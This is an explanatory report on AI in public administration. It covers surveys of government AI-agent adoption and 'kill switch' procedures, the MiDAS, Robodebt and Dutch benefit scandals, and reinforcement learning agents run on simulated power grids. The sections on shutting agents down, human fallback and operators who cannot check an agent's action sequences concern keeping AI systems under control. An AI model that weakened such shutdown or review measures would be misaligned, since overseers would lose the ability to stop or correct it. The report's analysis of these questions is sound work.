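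South Korea plans to take a similar step in December 2026, when AI Government24 moves beyond its pilot. Users will be able to ask for a document, prove their identity and receive it without filling in a form, starting with common documents such as the resident registration certificate. On 25 August the ministry also presented a national strategy for AI in government, under which AI will answer the public's enquiries around the clock (최, 2026, *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화*). Estonia's assistant, Bürokratt, answers questions about the services of 18 organisations, and the government hopes it will one day submit applications as well.

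These first tasks need little judgement. The state already holds the resident registration record, and an official only has to print a copy, so officials could easily take over even if an agent normally does the job unsupervised. Taking over would be harder if the same agent decided whether a disabled person could work.

The Alan Turing Institute, a UK research body, estimates that the UK's central government handles about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year that involve a decision, and that 84% of them are highly automatable. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them AI handles today.

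### Do 82% of US agencies use AI agents?

In March 2026 Salesforce, which sells AI agents, publicised a survey by the research firm IDC. Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government* (2026) reports that 82% of the government organisations surveyed had already adopted AI agents. The headline of a news story soon applied the figure to agencies in general, not only those surveyed, and beSpacific passed the story on in *Over 80% of US government agencies already use AI agents*.

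IDC surveyed 118 leaders from federal, state and local government. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is tolerable. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem because, according to Salesforce, 97.5% of them make the key decisions about adopting AI in their agencies or belong to the team that does. Agencies with such a team are more likely to have adopted something, and its members have a reason to present their work as a success. Route Fifty's *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption* (2026) reports that 60% of the leaders thought they were ahead of the private sector.

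"Adopted" can also mean very little. The same story on beSpacific cites IDC's own research as finding that few agencies had moved beyond pilots. Another survey from March 2026, Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), found that only 15% of more than 200 federal technology executives said their agencies had fully or partly put agents into use. Another 22% said their agencies were running a pilot, and 53% said they were exploring the idea or planning a pilot. Even counting the pilots as adoption gives only 37%, less than half of IDC's figure. IDC also included state and local governments, which could explain part of the gap, but a looser idea of adoption is a more likely reason.

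### Are half of government functions ready for agents?

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, sorts 70 functions of government by how well they suit AI agents. A function is a recurring piece of work, such as detecting fraud or calculating a benefit, whichever department does it. The report scores each function on how much public value an agent could add (its potential) and how complex it would be to introduce one responsibly. The two scores determine whether the function's readiness is high, medium or low. Half of the functions combine significant potential with manageable complexity.

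PYMNTS reports that half of the government functions assessed are ready for AI agents "now". The World Economic Forum says this depends on a government having the necessary skills and safeguards, and treats its global scores as a baseline that each country must adapt. The scores therefore describe how suitable a type of work is for agents, not whether a particular government is ready to use them. Benefit calculation, for example, has the same global score even if a government has no agents, poor data and no one to supervise agents. Half of the functions also may not be half of the work, since a function that occupies 50 people counts as much as one that occupies 50,000.

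Capgemini advises governments on technology and promotes AI agents to them in *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?*, so it has an interest in how much government work AI does. The report cites Capgemini's own survey of 350 public organisations, which found that 90% plan to "explore or deploy" agents within two to three years, though "explore" could mean only discussing them. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. A cancellation would suggest that the organisation didn't yet depend on the agent, as with the police forces that dropped PredPol.

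### Can federal agencies shut their agents down?

The same Market Connections survey found that 29% of US federal agencies have a documented "kill switch" procedure, meaning written instructions for shutting an agent down. PYMNTS also reports this finding, as fewer than a third, without naming a source. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing AI agents, sponsored the survey. The white paper recommends that agencies oversee all their agents from a single "control tower", and ServiceNow's chief technology officer for federal customers gave Government Executive the same advice. Central oversight could make it easier to stop a faulty agent, but if many agencies bought the same control tower, it would be one more system they could all lose at once.

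The 29% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the agencies had no AI agents in use and so had nothing to shut down. It would be more useful to know what share of the agencies already running agents have a shutdown procedure. That share could be much higher or lower than 29%.

Other answers in the survey seem inconsistent. Although 84% of agencies reported written policies for passing problems to a superior and 79% reported structured reviews after an incident, only 8% reported a defined framework for responding to incidents. Perhaps many agencies based the first two answers on their general rules for computer systems and the third on rules specific to AI agents. If so, some agencies without a kill switch procedure might still know how to disconnect an agent.

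In a survey of more than 100 federal respondents that the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran with Market Connections, 22% had not settled who is accountable when an AI agent causes a security incident, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey*.

Even with a perfect kill switch, an agency needs caseworkers who can take over when it shuts down an AI system. Without them, it can stop the harm from wrong decisions only by making no decisions at all.

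### Could the old channels take the work back?

People in South Korea could probably manage without the government's AI assistant for now. Most users typed keywords into it, which an ordinary search can handle, and the forms are still available. But the fallback is a website, which can also fail. In September 2025 a battery fire in a government data centre in Daejeon brought down all 709 systems there. Full recovery took 95 days, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the country's national AI strategy committee. If an assistant and its fallback website are housed in the same building, a fire there could disable both, and people would have to go to a community centre.

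In Virginia, 32% of about 550,000 permit and licence applications still can't be completed and paid for entirely online, so staff in several agencies handle paper as part of their normal work. Although nobody planned it as a fallback, this daily practice would let those agencies carry on without their computer systems. The state regards the paper applications as a backlog to clear, and the agencies with the most of them all plan to go fully digital, which will save applicants time but end that practice.

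Baiyun district moved the nine people who sorted complaints to supervision and coordination, so they could presumably go back to that work now if the AI system failed. In five years some will have left, and the rest may no longer know which department handles which complaints. Abu Dhabi would have a harder time if its platform failed, because only 2% of transactions take place outside digital channels. The offices that handle those transactions could hardly take on the other 98% at short notice.

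The published figures for these systems count users, transactions and days saved. Counting how many cases staff could complete in a week without the system would help to measure dependence. Michigan had to find this out under pressure when it went back to deciding fraud cases by hand.

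## What happened when earlier automated public services failed?

Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme did most of their harm while they were running, by sending people wrong decisions for 22 months in Michigan and about four years in Australia. The ten public bodies in the earlier illustration, by contrast, lost their system in an outage.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated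 System, or MiDAS, which went live in October 2013. A magazine account included in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly puts the cost at $44.4 million and lists three aims: paying only people who deserved benefits, handling claims faster, and saving money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff.

Michigan Public (2012) reported that the agency laid off 432 people in 2012 and expected to save about $35 million a year. It is less clear that automation was the reason. The agency said unemployment had fallen and it needed fewer of the extra employees it had hired. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) also attributes the layoffs to the improving economy, while Bridge Michigan treats them as part of the move to computers. Both explanations may be partly right, since an agency that expects a new system has less reason to keep staff through a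 quiet period.

MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" that the agency wrote. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The program had no way of judging intent, but if no answer came, it classified the claimant as having deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

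MiDAS then billed the claimant for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS began intercepting their tax refunds, and the agency could also take money from their wages.

Many people didn't appeal because they didn't know they had been accused. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped collecting benefits in 2013, didn't respond to a questionnaire that MiDAS posted to her online account in 2014. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She later admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails. Grant Bauserman protested in time after the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund the following June and didn't clear him until the end of September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

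The agency also averaged people's wages. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, while claimants reported their work week by week. If the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, someone who worked in January and lost the job in February appeared to be working in March. The consulting firm CSG had recommended spreading earnings this way when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. It had also recommended that an examiner review every decision the system proposed, but the agency let MiDAS make fraud findings by itself.

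### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The best-known figure is a 93% error rate, which comes from a review of computer-made decisions at Michigan's unemployment agency that became public in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2017). Metro Times' *Mich. calls for review of Unemployment Insurance Agency, replaces director* reports that the review covered more than 22,000 cases. The state finished a larger review in August 2017, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that the state auditor had already counted the outcomes of appeals against fraud findings.

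| Fraud findings examined | Number | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that reached a judge | Not reported | 92% |
| First computer-made findings reviewed | Over 22,000 | 93% |
| All computer-made findings without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings that the computer started and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The appeals figure covers only people who chose to appeal, and they may have had stronger cases than those who didn't. It also counts cases that judges dismissed, changed or sent back to the agency. The agency also did badly in appeals that didn't involve fraud, winning only 21% of them.

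The figures from the full review are more useful because they cover everyone who didn't appeal. Together they imply that about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong. In most of these cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The 85% therefore measures how often MiDAS was wrong to find fraud, not the share of claimants who owed nothing.

Carr and the magazine report that Chan and colleagues cite both give 40,000 as the number of people falsely accused. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the same number for all the people whose fraud cases the agency set out to review, whether or not those cases were wrongly decided. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and the state didn't publish how many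 of them it had wrongly accused.

The lower reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but those cases may have differed from the start. Staff could also make findings using the same logic trees as the computer. In the agency's review of such cases, 72% of the reversals came from averaging quarterly wages, so an investigator who applied that rule correctly would still have accused the wrong people. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice.

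It isn't always clear whether a person was involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's records showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each change in the case. The changes were made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that some of the errors came from a fault in importing data, which meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

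### How Michigan stopped it and what people got back

The director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ordered the automatic fraud decisions to stop in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Trained staff then resumed making these decisions. A 2017 settlement made the new practices binding, and the state later passed a law against fraud findings based only on mismatches identified by a computer.

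Staff finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017. They got through about 14,500 in roughly the first four months of that year, or 3,600 a month. MiDAS and the staff working with it had produced about 3,100 fraud findings a month. The comparison is rough, since checking an old file may take less time than investigating a new case, but it suggests that people could handle the volume. Michigan therefore seems to have used MiDAS for fraud decisions without depending on it. The rest of the system was harder to give up, and in 2024 the agency was still working towards a replacement, which it hoped to have in use by 2025.

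The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. By then some had lost homes or cars, or gone bankrupt. They had waited nearly nine years, partly because the state argued that they couldn't sue it for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument only in July 2022.

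Plaintiffs in a separate federal case got less. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court cleared two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown that the supervisors violated clearly established law.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. In its 2015 budget, the government expected about A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures that included the scheme. Robodebt compared the yearly income in tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Officials had previously investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, and if they couldn't, the system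 could divide the yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

If someone earns A$2,600 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the year's other 24, averaging the A$5,200 total gives A$200 per fortnight. A person who reported their earnings correctly then seems to have hidden A$200 in each of the 24 fortnights without work.

In a simplified example of how this becomes a debt, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

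| | Each of 24 fortnights without work | Each of 2 fortnights with work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 0 | 2,600 |
| Benefit correctly paid | 500 | 0 |
| Income after averaging | 200 | 200 |
| Benefit due after averaging | 450 | 450 |

The average makes it look as if the person received A$50 too much in each of 24 fortnights, an alleged debt of A$1,200. It also implies that the government owes the person A$450 for each of the two fortnights with work. If the calculation included this A$900, the debt would fall to A$300. If it counted only overpayments, the person would get a bill for the whole A$1,200. The correct debt is zero. To prove this, the person would need payslips or bank statements showing when the money arrived, possibly from several years earlier.

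The government claimed over A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts between 2015 and 2019, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge said about 433,000 people were affected. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes through private debt collectors.

Robodebt has no error rate that can be compared with Michigan's 85%. According to APRA (2024), a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. The government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, including any owed by people it really had overpaid, without working out how many such people there were.

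The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, while facing a court challenge, and the prime minister apologised in June 2020. The class action brought A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day it appeared.

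### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People can cause similar harm without handing decisions to a computer. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud, mostly in the 2010s. A computer model chose some of the applications for checking and treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. But officials handled the cases. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the bill, and for years the courts agreed. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Replacing the model with a careful clerk would have spared some parents an investigation, but parents who had made a mistake would still have had to repay the whole year's benefit.

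### Why did correction take so long?

In both Michigan and Australia, people had to prove the system wrong, which made appeals difficult and hid the errors. Someone who had moved house and never saw the questionnaire looked the same in MiDAS as someone with no defence, and the agency recorded both as fraud. To a manager looking only at the totals, the system would have appeared to catch far more cheats than the staff ever had. Court records establish that the agency treated a failure to respond as fraud. The claim that this misled managers is an inference, though the director who eventually stopped the fraud decisions testified that, apart from occasional hiccups, MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do".

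Few people in Michigan could both notice an error and correct it. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she couldn't stop a collection, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If someone called her unit to dispute a decision, her staff had to tell them to hang up and call customer service. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

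The evidence that the layoffs caused this is weaker. The agency had been advised to include an examiner's review and chose a system without one. More staff wouldn't have helped much if checking the decisions wasn't part of their job. The layoffs may still have made the agency more eager to automate decisions and slower to answer calls about them.

Michigan and Australia both had a financial reason to continue their programs, which probably also delayed correction. Carr lists raising revenue among Michigan's aims, and Metro Times reports that the state seized more than $15 million from claimants in 2015. In Australia, ending Robodebt meant giving up savings that were already in the budget. This evidence doesn't prove that any particular official ignored an error to protect the money.

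There is better evidence that officials disregarded warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the Michigan agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant in the case, so he had an interest in saying this, and the court couldn't tell which director he had warned. The court was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so its account isn't a final finding of fact. But emails show that in September 2015, after the agency switched off the automatic decisions, its director was still arguing with the US Department of Labor about whether those decisions had been allowed. In November, the department formally found that the decisions had broken federal rules.

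The Australian findings are stronger because they come from a completed public inquiry. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that officials knew from the beginning that the scheme conflicted with social security law. The head of the commission accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide this, The Daily Aus reports. Lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner might each have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The scheme took four years to stop, which shows that even several independent checks can fail to stop an automated system quickly.

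### Would a capable AI model have caught the errors?

MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied fixed rules, so they are poor evidence about how often modern AI models make mistakes. A language model could have read a claimant's explanation, which MiDAS could not do. It could probably also have pointed out that a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money, or that a returned letter might explain why a claimant hadn't answered. A model that checked every case before a bill went out might have spared many people from wrongful bills.

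But people had made the same observations. Geskey objected to Michigan's rules, and Australian officials knew that averaging was legally doubtful. A model's warnings would have gone to the managers who had disregarded the earlier ones. A model with the power to hold back a bill could have done more, but Michigan had rejected a proposal to give its own examiners a similar power. A model also couldn't have recovered records that the agency had failed to import. And a model that followed an agency instruction to treat silence as fraud would have made the same accusations.

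Michigan's review would be a good test of how much difference a capable model could make, because the state now has decisions on tens of thousands of old cases. Researchers could give a model the information the agency had at the time, once with the agency's rules and once with only the text of the law, and compare its answers with the results of the review. If the model did well only without the agency's rules, the rules would have been the main problem. The review may contain mistakes, so experts would also need to recheck the cases where it and the model disagreed.

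Errors by modern models might also be harder to undo. MiDAS applied the same rule to everyone, so once reviewers understood what was wrong with averaging, they knew which other cases to reopen. An AI agent that weighs each case separately could make fewer errors, but each would have a different cause, so an agency that discovered one might have to reopen every file.

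## How does reinforcement learning run a simulated power grid?

Mistakes on a power grid must be corrected much faster than mistakes in a benefits office. Michigan's automatic fraud findings ran for 22 months, but an overloaded power line can disconnect within minutes and shift its load onto other lines. Researchers therefore train AI agents on simulated grids, where a blackout harms nobody. The best agents can keep a small simulated grid running for weeks at a time, in large part because they use hand-written rules and test actions on a physical model of the grid before taking them.

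### What a transmission operator does

A *transmission operator* keeps a high-voltage grid in balance and its lines within their limits. Its staff work in a control centre day and night. They can open and close switches at distant substations and tell power stations to produce more or less.

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes three conditions that grid staff must meet at all times. First, generation has to match demand. If it falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America, and a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole grid. Second, voltage has to stay within about 10% of its normal level. Third, each line has to stay within its thermal limit, because current heats the metal and a hot line sags towards the ground. Kelly and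 colleagues blame the North American blackout of 2003 on a line that sagged until the current jumped to the ground.

The grid must also meet these conditions after losing any single component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this *N-1 security*.

Suppose a city draws 120 MW from a distant power station over three identical lines, each limited to 50 MW. Each line carries 40 MW. Its *line loading* is the current on the line divided by the most it can safely carry, which is 0.8 here if we use power in place of current. If one line fails, the other two carry 60 MW each and their loading rises to 1.2. If both then trip, the city loses the whole supply. To prevent this, the operator can order a *redispatch*, which tells some generators to produce more and others less. If a power station in the city produces 20 MW more and the distant one 20 MW less, the two lines carry 50 MW each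 and their loading falls to 1.0.

The grid wasn't N-1 secure, although it looked safe at a loading of 0.8. To make it secure, the operator would have to shift the 20 MW before anything failed, so that the three lines carried only 100 MW between them. Customers would then pay for the more expensive local power every day, even when no line fails. An agent that could reliably relieve the lines in the minutes after a fault would save that money. But the grid would then be safe only while the agent was working, so the operator could come to depend on it.

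### Relieving a line without changing generation

Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines in or out, splitting or joining parts of a substation, redispatch, and cutting off customers. The first two are *topology actions*, which change how lines, generators and loads are connected.

Switching can't help in the three-line example because the two remaining lines already share the power equally and can't carry 120 MW between them. It can help in a meshed grid, where power has several unequal routes and more of it flows along those with less resistance (strictly, impedance), regardless of their limits.

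Suppose two generators at one substation produce 45 MW each for a town. The direct line to the town and a longer detour each have a limit of 50 MW. The detour has twice the resistance, so it carries 30 MW while the direct line carries 60 MW, a loading of 1.2. The substation has two *busbars*, metal bars that its lines and generators connect to. If the operator connects one generator and the direct line to one busbar, and the other generator and the detour to the other, each route carries 45 MW. The highest loading falls from 1.2 to 0.9 without changing either generator's output.

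However, only one line now carries power from each generator, so losing either line would cut off half the supply. A more cautious operator would use only settings that leave at least two lines on each busbar.

Opening and closing switches costs almost nothing, but operators do it less than they could. Kelly and colleagues explain that the usual software can't simulate all the options in time, so operators rely mostly on experience. That worked when power came from a few predictable stations, but wind and solar power make flows harder to predict.

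### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning solves problems by trial and error, and researchers usually describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains how the parts of this process correspond to Grid2Op, a free grid simulator started by RTE, the French transmission operator.

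| Part of the problem | What it is in Grid2Op |
|---|---|
| Observation (*s*) | Line loadings, generation, demand, the state of the switches, planned maintenance |
| Action (*a*) | Change a substation's connections, switch a line, adjust generators or batteries, or do nothing |
| Transition | The grid five minutes later, given the action, new demand and weather, and any faults |
| Reward (*r*) | A number the researcher defines, such as 1 for every step the grid survives |
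| Discount factor (*γ*) | A number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses |

The *policy*, written *π*, is the learned rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes. It is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the first step, *r*₁ the reward for the next, and so on. E is the average over everything that could happen if the agent starts from *s* and follows its policy.

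The discount factor, *γ*, determines how much future rewards count. With five-minute steps and *γ* = 0.99, a reward an hour ahead counts for 89% of an immediate one, but a reward a day ahead counts for less than 6%, so training would give the agent little reason to prevent tomorrow's blackout. With *γ* = 0.999, a reward a day ahead counts for 75%.

A blackout may result from an action the agent took hours earlier, and the agent has to learn which of its many actions caused it. It needs a great many blackouts to learn this, so it can't train on a real grid.

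### The rules of Grid2Op

A simulated week in Grid2Op has 2,016 steps of five minutes each. At each step the agent observes the whole grid and may act. A solver then calculates how power flows through every line. The agent can't observe future demand, weather or faults, but it can simulate an action's effect on the current grid.

If a line stays overloaded for too long (two steps, or ten minutes, in some versions of the grids), the simulator disconnects it, and the agent has to wait before reconnecting it. After changing a line or substation, the agent must also wait for a *cooldown* period before changing it again. By default, the agent may alter only one substation and one line per step. The run ends early if any customers or generators lose their connection to the grid.

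The simulator controls voltage and matches generation to demand, so the agent has to learn to meet only one of a transmission operator's three conditions, keeping lines within their limits. By default, it doesn't have to keep the grid N-1 secure, but some versions of the simulator disconnect lines without warning, which penalizes an agent that leaves no margin.

### Why there are so many switch settings

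A substation in Grid2Op normally has two busbars, and each of its *n* elements (line ends, generators, loads and batteries) can connect to either. That gives 2ⁿ settings, but swapping the two busbars makes no difference, so only half are distinct. Some of these cut off generators, loads or batteries by putting them on a busbar with no line. A substation with a total of *m* generators, loads and batteries has 2ᵐ − 1 such settings, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ᵐ + 1.

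A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has seven elements, three of which aren't lines. It therefore has 64 − 8 + 1 = 57 usable settings. Each extra line roughly doubles the number.

Van der Sar and colleagues count the substation settings available to an agent on three standard test grids.

| Substations | Lines | Substation settings to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 178 |
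| 36 | 59 | 66,810 |
| 118 | 186 | 72,957 |

The number rises steeply between the first two grids because of a few large substations. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) report in *RL2Grid* that a single substation on the larger grids can have over 65,000 settings.

These are the choices for one step, but many overloads need more than one change. Two steps in a row on the 36-substation grid allow about 4.5 billion combinations. The whole grid can be in even more states, because each substation's settings can be combined with those of every other substation. Ten substations with 57 settings each would allow about 360 quadrillion states.

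### How one successful agent chooses an action

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both parts of a grid-control competition in 2020. Its agent goes through the same loop every five simulated minutes:

1. It simulates doing nothing. If no line would exceed its limit, it leaves the grid alone or moves it back towards its normal switch settings.
2. If a line would exceed its limit, a neural network gives a probability to each of about 1,000 actions, and the agent keeps the most probable ones.
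3. It simulates each action on this shortlist.
4. It takes the action with the lowest risk, calculated from the line loadings.

Reinforcement learning produced only the neural network that makes the shortlist, and the simulator supplied the physics. The team wrote the rules by hand, including the loading threshold, the measure of risk and an instruction to reconnect lost lines as soon as possible. It also used simple expert rules to cut more than 60,000 possible actions to about 1,000.

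The reward was simply how long the grid survived. The team trained the neural network partly with an evolutionary method, which makes many slightly different copies of a network, tests them, and moves the network towards the copies that did best. The evolutionary method added about 10 points to the team's score, according to Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. Training took 30 minutes on 500 processor cores.

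Nearly all later agents have a similar structure. Almost every agent in van der Sar and colleagues' survey acts only above some threshold, most often a line loading between 0.9 and 1.0. The top ten teams in each part of the 2020 competition all simulated actions before choosing one, including the teams that used reinforcement learning. Marot and colleagues write that the teams did not totally trust decisions made by reinforcement learning alone.

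### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

RTE started the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions in 2019 to interest AI researchers in the problem. Over time, the organisers used larger grids and added difficulties from real operation.

| Competition | Substations | Main addition | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only | Reinforcement learning (two winners) |
| 2020, first | 36 | Planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a network shaped like the grid |
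| 2020, robustness | 36 | Attacks on lines | Baidu's learned shortlist and simulation |
| 2020, adaptability | 118 | Changing share of renewable power | The same |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Hand-written modules around a learned network |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries and very little fossil fuel | Tree search, plus an optimiser for redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | Reinforcement learning, plus an optimiser for redispatch |

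The attacks came from a simple program, the *opponent*, that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. Training against it made agents much better at withstanding attacks. Marot and colleagues report that an agent trained without attacks scored 58 on a grid without them and 19 on a grid with them. Baidu's winning agent, which had trained against the opponent, fell from 71 to 61.

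In the 2020 robustness and adaptability competitions, each agent ran the grid for 24 weeks that it hadn't seen before. Doing nothing scored 0, an immediate blackout scored −100, and surviving the whole week scored 80. Reducing costs as well could earn up to 20 more points, but no team earned any of them.

Baidu scored 59.26 in the robustness part, while the organisers' own expert system, which used hand-written rules and no learning, scored about 25. The best rule-based entry scored 41.38 and finished fifth. The leading agents all failed in the same nine of the 24 weeks, most of them in winter, when demand is highest.

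In the adaptability part, where the share of renewable power changed, Baidu scored 51.06. The runner-up scored 49.32 with an expert system that simulated an ordered list of 200 actions. So learning helped a good deal against attacks but hardly at all with changes in the share of renewable power.

Huawei's team, which came second in the robustness part, built its agent in stages whose scores show roughly what learning added. A hand-designed program that simulated 200 actions scored between 40 and 45, and a neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40. Reinforcement learning raised the network's score to nearly 50 in the team's tests, though the agent scored 46.89 on the final leaderboard. Most of the score therefore came from choosing useful actions and simulating them, and reinforcement learning added a few points.

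The winner of the 2022 competition combined a learned policy with a tree search, which simulates several actions in a row. The second-placed team used no learning, only a brute-force search through 314 actions and an optimiser for redispatch. It had tried reinforcement learning and got no better results. The third-placed team picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch and chose the combination that most reduced the highest line loading.

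#### The "super-human" sequence

In one simulated December week in 2020, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Its power moved to smaller lines nearby, and several became overloaded as demand rose. Over the next four hours, Baidu's agent made 20 changes, some in combinations of three to five. It was the only agent to survive the attack. Marot and colleagues called some of these sequences "super-human" because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions.

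The agent then failed after another attack, which Marot and colleagues thought a person could most probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent would be better at assisting the operator than at running the grid alone. But an operator who can't follow a five-step sequence has little way to judge the advice and would have to trust the simulation. The UK prison officer had much the same difficulty with a suggestion based on reports that staff couldn't check.

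### RL2Grid

Competition results are hard to compare because each team chose its own observations and list of actions. RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues built with several grid operators, standardizes both. Its 39 tasks use grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The agent switches lines and substations in 32 of the tasks and adjusts generators and batteries in the other seven. Every run lasts a month instead of the usual week, and the number of available switching actions ranges from 50 to more than 73,000.

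Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms, which picked an action directly instead of simulating a shortlist as Baidu's agent did. The table gives the results for *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each number is the average share of the month that the grid survived. The agent could choose from only 50 actions, which had been selected as promising using earlier simulations.

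| Grid | PPO alone | With a rule to do nothing below 95% loading | With a rule that also restores normal settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36, with maintenance and attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118, with maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

One hand-written rule made the agent nearly perfect on the small grid. The other algorithms improved too. *DQN*, which learns a value for each action and picks the highest-valued one, raised its survival rate from 0.07 to 0.86 with the do-nothing rule. The rules also helped on the larger grids, but no algorithm in these tests kept the grid running for 30% of the month. Letting PPO adjust generators instead of switching didn't solve the problem, as its survival rate ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

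These numbers probably understate what the algorithms can do. Marchesini and colleagues stopped training after 48 hours, and the versions with rules completed fewer steps in that time because the rules take extra computing. They also didn't run the competition winners on the same tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the best specialised agents would do.

Marchesini and colleagues tried to train a safer agent by adding penalties for overloading lines and for cutting off customers, using a version of PPO designed to respect such limits. Even on the 14-substation grid, the agent controlled the grid poorly and broke the overload limits by more than agents trained without the penalties did. A real operator can't accept that, because operators put these limits before everything else.

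### The best results of 2025 and 2026

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report one of the best recent results, though on the smallest grid. They compared several methods on a grid of 14 substations over runs of 8,064 steps, or four simulated weeks.

| Method | Share of steps survived |
|---|---|
| Basic DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO with redispatch | 20.7% |
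| PPO with switching | 40.3% |
| Tuned PPO with rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a simple reward | 98.4% |

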